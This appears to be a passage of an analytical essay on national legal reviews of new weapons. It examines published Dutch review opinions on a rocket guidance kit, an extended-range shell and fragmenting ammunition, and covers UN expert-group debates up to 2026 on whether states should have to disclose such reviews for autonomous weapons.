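The most instructive example is an opinion on a kit that turns unguided 70 mm rockets into laser-guided ones. Dutch Apache helicopters fire these rockets. The commission's working group, the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik, wrote the opinion, *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022). The titles of all the group's opinions begin with these words.

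The group first sets out the rules against attacking civilians, indiscriminate attacks and excessive civilian harm. It then reasons that the kit makes the law easier to obey because it makes an existing rocket more accurate without changing its explosive effect. The opinion goes beyond this reasoning, which would have been a formality on its own.

The group had also read an American airworthiness memorandum on what happens if ground crew set the kit incorrectly when they load the rockets. The guidance does not work, and the rocket flies a different path from an ordinary unguided one. The group concluded that this could turn the rocket into an indiscriminate weapon. It acknowledged that a review does not normally cover misuse or incompetence, but considered the danger serious enough to raise. It approved the kit on condition that the armed forces set up safeguards to ensure that crews set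 it carefully and that someone checks the settings. It also required further assessment of health, safety and environmental risks.

This kind of evidence was missing when Minor wrote in 2016 that there was little sign of reviews preventing problems. The reviewers found a way the weapon could become unlawful and, rather than stop it, attached a condition to deal with the problem. The opinion does not disclose how far a wrongly set rocket strays, how often crews make the mistake, or whether the safeguards now exist.

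Publication also lets outsiders check the reasoning. In another *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022), the working group considered a 155 mm artillery shell with a device that extends its range. The group wrote that greater range raises no legal problem in itself unless the shell becomes less accurate. For standard shells, it gave a circular error probable (the radius of a circle that contains half the impacts) of about 150 to 250 metres. For the new shell at its maximum range of 39 kilometres, it gave separate probable errors of 128 metres in length and 21 metres in width. It concluded that the new shell was no less accurate than standard shells.

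The two sets of figures use different measures, but a reader can convert between them. If "probable error" has its usual meaning, half the shells land within 128 metres of the average distance and half within 21 metres of the average line. Assuming the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviations are about 190 and 31 metres, and a circle containing half the impacts has a radius of roughly 130 metres. That supports the group's conclusion. However, firing tables normally show how widely shells scatter around their average point of impact, not how far that point is from the target. If the figure for standard shells includes both kinds of error, the comparison makes the new shell look better than it should. The opinion does not explain what either figure includes.

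The group also warned that a longer range could cause political concern, because Dutch howitzers had fired shells of this calibre in the battle of Chora in Afghanistan in 2007 and a court case about the battle was in preparation. The government disclosed this warning, which suggests that it wanted to do more than reassure people.

Another *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022) covers two kinds of cannon ammunition that break into solid fragments. The working group finds that the ban on cluster munitions does not apply because the fragments contain no explosive, and that the ban on undetectable fragments does not apply because X-rays can show them. To decide whether the ammunition causes unnecessary suffering, the group compares it with several smaller rounds fired at the same target, and sees no reason why the wounds would be worse. It finds no breach of the rule on environmental damage, but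 warns that some of the metals could attract political attention because parliament had called for an international moratorium on heavy metals in ammunition. It suggests that troops could record where they fire one of the two types. The opinion ends by noting that the ministry may publish it without the chemical data, to protect the producer.

Each of the three opinions lists the Netherlands among the countries already using the weapon under review, although the 2014 decision requires the working group's advice before the ministry asks for quotations. The group may have reviewed these weapons late, or the lists may include purchases that were still being planned. The website dates the opinions 12 May 2022, but the texts themselves are undated and do not record when the minister approved them, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

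The lists also include the United Kingdom as a user of the rocket kit and Australia as a user of the shell. Both governments would have had to carry out their own reviews, but only the Dutch reasoning about these weapons is public.

None of these three weapons chooses its own targets. The opinions show how Dutch reviewers deal with accuracy, wounds and mistakes by ground crew, but they don't show what error rate the reviewers would accept from software that has to distinguish tractors from troop carriers.

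## Why disclose voluntarily, and did the three states oppose a duty to do so?

The Dutch ministry published its opinions mainly to strengthen accountability and public support at home. In Geneva, governments said disclosure could also make other states less suspicious of their weapons. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held an event on the subject on 17 October 2024. According to UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said voluntary exchanges could increase transparency and confidence. They could also help states improve their own reviews and provide a model for states thinking of starting.

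### What another state can infer

Suppose the army stations its imaginary drone near a border. The neighbouring government cannot inspect the software, so it may assume that the drone attacks any vehicle, and rush to buy something similar. The army then explains that a legal office must approve every new weapon before the ministry signs a contract, that engineers must supply test data on mistaken identification, and that the lawyers can restrict how troops use the weapon.

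The neighbour can now infer that lawyers with no stake in the purchase have probably examined the drone. If the drone kills farmers, the neighbour also knows to ask what the test data showed and whether the lawyers set any restrictions. If the neighbour describes its own procedure in return, each side has a little less reason to assume the worst.

All of this depends on the state describing its review procedure accurately. The Dutch rules say that the commission should examine every new tactic. It does not, and outsiders know this only because the ministry admitted it. Even an accurate description of procedure leaves out the standard that reviewers apply, so the neighbour cannot tell whether they would accept 5 mistakes per 1,000 vehicles or 50.

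A weapons review cannot reassure a government that fears invasion, because it tests whether a weapon is lawful. A drone that never confuses a tractor with a troop carrier is a greater threat to a neighbour's army than one that often does. Disclosure can ease a narrower fear, that the other side will field weapons that hit civilians or attack when nobody intended it. That fear matters with autonomous weapons, because an unintended attack near a border could start a fight that neither government wanted.

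The audience matters too. A paper submitted to the GGE at least reaches Russia and China, which were absent from Australia's 2024 expert meeting.

### Help for states that have no procedure

Disclosure is easier to justify as a way to teach other states. A ministry setting up its first review process could copy Australia's rule that lawyers take part at every decision gate, the British practice of listing the evidence in footnotes, and the Dutch mix of legal, technical and medical staff.

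Copying a procedure is easier than carrying out reviews, however. At the UN event, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said reviews are hard because states must decide what they cover and when to do them, find reviewers with technical expertise, and design tests for new technology. He added that reviews could extend to cyber operations and to AI systems that only advise commanders. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC called for money and other support for countries that lack the means. He also argued that states need some common understanding of how the law applies to new technologies before their reviews of those technologies can be useful.

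A small country that imports the drone needs to know how often it makes mistakes, but Australia and the United Kingdom have not published that kind of information about any weapon. The Dutch opinion on the artillery shell would be more useful to that country than any description of procedure, because it contains figures the buyer's engineers can check.

UNODA was building an online portal where states could share information about their reviews. Beyza Unal, who headed UNODA's science and technology section, said at the event that she expected the portal to be working in 2025. It is unclear whether it opened on schedule.

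### The diplomatic motive

Critics of voluntary disclosure have reason to suspect that states also disclose to weaken the case for a new treaty, since a well-described review system is evidence that existing law works. Australia's own military says the country wrote its two papers to show that existing law was adequate.

The *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), lists policy options ranging from a binding treaty to no further legal measures. One option between these is to improve weapons reviews, with information sharing or "an annual review mechanism through the CCW". The chair also recorded the point that states could combine these options.

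The campaign group Article 36 would not accept reviews as a substitute for a treaty. In *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes* (2017), it wrote that national reviews alone "will certainly not be a sufficient mechanism" for dealing with autonomy. It wanted a specific legal obligation to ensure human control, so that reviewers would have to test weapons against it. The objection is strong because reviewers still have no common standard of control to apply. If two of them reached opposite conclusions about the drone, publishing both opinions would expose the disagreement without resolving it.

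The United Kingdom gave its reason for disclosure in September 2026, during the GGE's last week of work on a draft text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the British delegate as saying that the GGE had long recognised the importance of reviews, and that sharing review practices would build "international confidence" in the standards that states apply. This is a reason for states to share information, but it doesn't explain why they could do without new rules.

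A better reply is that the campaign group's own proposal relied on national reviews to put a treaty into effect, so it would be useful for states to disclose how they review weapons whether or not a treaty follows. The motive still matters because it affects what a government discloses. A government that wants to show that existing law is enough has little reason to describe a case in which its reviewers did not know how to apply that law.

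The suspicion fits the Netherlands least well, since it asked for openness about outcomes and published some of its reviewers' doubts. Australia's position had also moved somewhat since 2018, when it considered a ban premature. In September 2026 it told the GGE that "any future negotiation of an instrument" would have to settle how one paragraph on manufacturing and transfers would work in practice. Australia was now discussing what a treaty would need to contain, though it was not asking for one.

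### Did any of the three oppose a duty?

None of the three appears to have told the GGE that it opposed a duty to disclose reviews, but the proposals under discussion gave them little occasion to. Argentina submitted a paper on strengthening review mechanisms in 2018 and a questionnaire in March 2019. Because every government answers the same questions, readers can compare the replies more easily than the papers that Australia and the United Kingdom wrote for themselves. But no state had to answer the questionnaire. The annual mechanism in the 2019 summary might have gone further, but the chair did not say who supported it or what states would have had to report.

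The United Kingdom came closest to taking a position. In September 2026 it wanted the sentence on conducting reviews to follow the existing legal requirement more closely, and said that the "particular value" of the paragraph lay in encouraging voluntary exchange. This shows a clear preference for voluntary sharing, but it is weaker evidence of opposition to a duty, because the draft under discussion did not contain one. The United Kingdom had earlier warned that national security would always limit openness, which suggests that it would resist a broad duty to publish. It could still accept a duty to describe its procedure, since it has already done so in public.

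In the same debate, Australia commented on paragraphs about testing, predictability and accountability, and accepted the rest of the text as it stood, including the voluntary wording. It gave no reason for accepting that wording. A delegation may stay silent because it agrees, has more urgent points to make, or has heard an ally speak already, so Australia's silence should not count as opposition to a duty to disclose.

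Australia has openly supported reporting in general. Its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting as CCW/MSP/2025/WP.18, supports the existing reporting requirements under the convention's compliance mechanism and its protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war, because reporting "promotes trust and confidence". It also urges states that have fallen behind to submit their reports. Australia did not mention weapons reviews, and a government can consistently support reports about clearing old explosives while keeping its legal advice on new missiles secret. Even so, Australia cannot easily object to compulsory reporting in principle.

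In 2023 Australia and the United Kingdom co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons, which set out prohibitions and other measures based on existing humanitarian law. This shows that the two governments were willing to write rules down, but it is weak evidence about whether they would accept a new duty to publish their weapons reviews, because existing law does not require states to publish them.

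The Netherlands asked for more disclosure than Australia or the United Kingdom did, though both its 2019 statement and its earlier joint paper with Switzerland left the choice to each government. It accepted a legal duty at home under the Open Government Act, but it does not appear to have asked the GGE to impose one on other states.

The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026 and was responsible for its draft. A chair has to write what 128 states might accept, so the draft's voluntary wording is not evidence of what the Netherlands wanted. Speaking for his own country at the UN event in 2024, he said that reviews increased transparency, accountability and public support for defence purchases.

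Gisel, however, reminded participants at the same event of the Protocol's Article 84, on sharing laws and regulations. If the ICRC is right that the article covers review procedures, part of the disclosure that the GGE called voluntary is already a duty for Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, though they owe it only to other parties to the Protocol.

### The case against a duty

The obvious objection to disclosure is that a published review could expose a weapon's weaknesses, or information that allies and manufacturers supplied in confidence. Even announcing only that a weapon had passed review could reveal that it existed.

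Governments also commonly treat legal advice as privileged, meaning that the client can keep it confidential. Privilege is meant to let lawyers be frank, because a reviewer who expects foreign diplomats and opposing counsel to read the opinion may leave out a doubt or raise it only in conversation.

A duty to disclose could also discourage reviews. If every review had to be disclosed, a government outside the Protocol that had been reviewing its weapons as a matter of policy might stop reviewing them rather than disclose. Others might publish a standard paragraph stating that each weapon was lawful, which would meet the duty without providing useful information.

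### The case for one

Voluntary disclosure reveals most about the states with the least to hide. A government that has no review procedure, or whose generals ignore the one it has, will not submit a paper about it. If there were a duty to disclose, that government would at least be in breach if it stayed silent. A duty would also address the worry that disclosure helps rivals who disclose nothing in return, since they would have to disclose too.

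Australia's figures on the protocol about explosive remnants of war suggest that a reporting duty with a standard form would produce many more descriptions of weapons reviews than working papers have. In 2025, 59 states submitted reports under the protocol, the highest number ever. They made up nearly two-thirds of the parties, although all were required to report. Minor counted only six states that outlined their review procedures at the CCW's 2015 meetings. This comparison overstates the effect of a duty, because clearing old munitions is less sensitive than assessing new weapons, and delegations in 2015 were giving speeches rather than filling in an annual form.

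Almost all the arguments against a duty to disclose concern the results of reviews and the reasoning behind them. A government can describe its procedure without revealing anything about a particular weapon, as all three states have shown. A duty limited to procedure would be modest, and outsiders would still be unable to tell whether reviews change anything. Publishing outcomes would show this, but a duty to do so would need exceptions, and each government would decide when they applied.

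### What Dutch publication shows about secrecy

The Dutch opinions are good evidence against the claim that reviews are too sensitive to publish at all. The opinion on the artillery shell was detailed enough for readers to check its reasoning about accuracy.

They are less helpful on the hardest cases. A country that develops a secret weapon has more to lose from publishing its review than one that buys a known product such as the rocket kit. For target-selecting software, error rates and the conditions that cause errors are the most useful facts for outsiders, and also the ones an enemy would most want to know.

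In den Bosch gave a commercial argument that supports disclosure. He said reviews made weapons more reliable because manufacturers build to the results and limits that reviewers identify. If manufacturers do this, publishing the criteria could help them design lawful weapons, even if some test data has to remain confidential.

The Dutch opinions do not yet show whether publication makes lawyers less frank. Some contain frank warnings, but the opinions are undated, so the lawyers may have written them for colleagues before the ministry decided to publish. If the ministry dated the opinions, comparing those written before and after the decision would be a fair test.

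### What the GGE and the review conference decided

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood on 18 December 2025, says that states "should" conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons. The next sentence encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions. "Practices" most naturally means procedures and methods. The draft does not call on states to disclose the result of any review.

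The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the GGE that March, that the section's provisions should become legal requirements. It did not comment on the sentence about exchanging practices, so disclosure was not its main concern either.

By September, states were arguing over the duty to review weapons itself. The draft said that states "must" review them in accordance with their obligations under international law. Ukraine rejected the argument that this would impose Article 36 on states that had chosen not to join the Protocol. Peru worried that the words "as appropriate" might seem to weaken an existing duty. While states were still divided over the duty to review weapons, they were unlikely to accept a duty to tell others about the reviews.

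The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September and opened that day's session by explaining that he had changed the paragraph to address concerns about "varying national obligations" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Australia and the United Kingdom reacted favourably to the draft as a whole, and Armenia welcomed that it still included legal reviews.

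The GGE adopted its report by consensus the next day, and UNODA (2026) lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegations were changing the text until the end, so the adopted wording on sharing may differ from the December draft. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records that In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

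The GGE asked the CCW's November review conference to endorse these elements and decide what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that most states there supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding. Løvold, who works for the campaigning organisation Lex International, regards this as a failure. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the agreement a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

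Because consensus is required, any other party could keep a duty to report on weapons reviews out of the instrument, even if Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands all came to support it. The three states could still agree on such a duty outside the CCW, among themselves or with other willing states.
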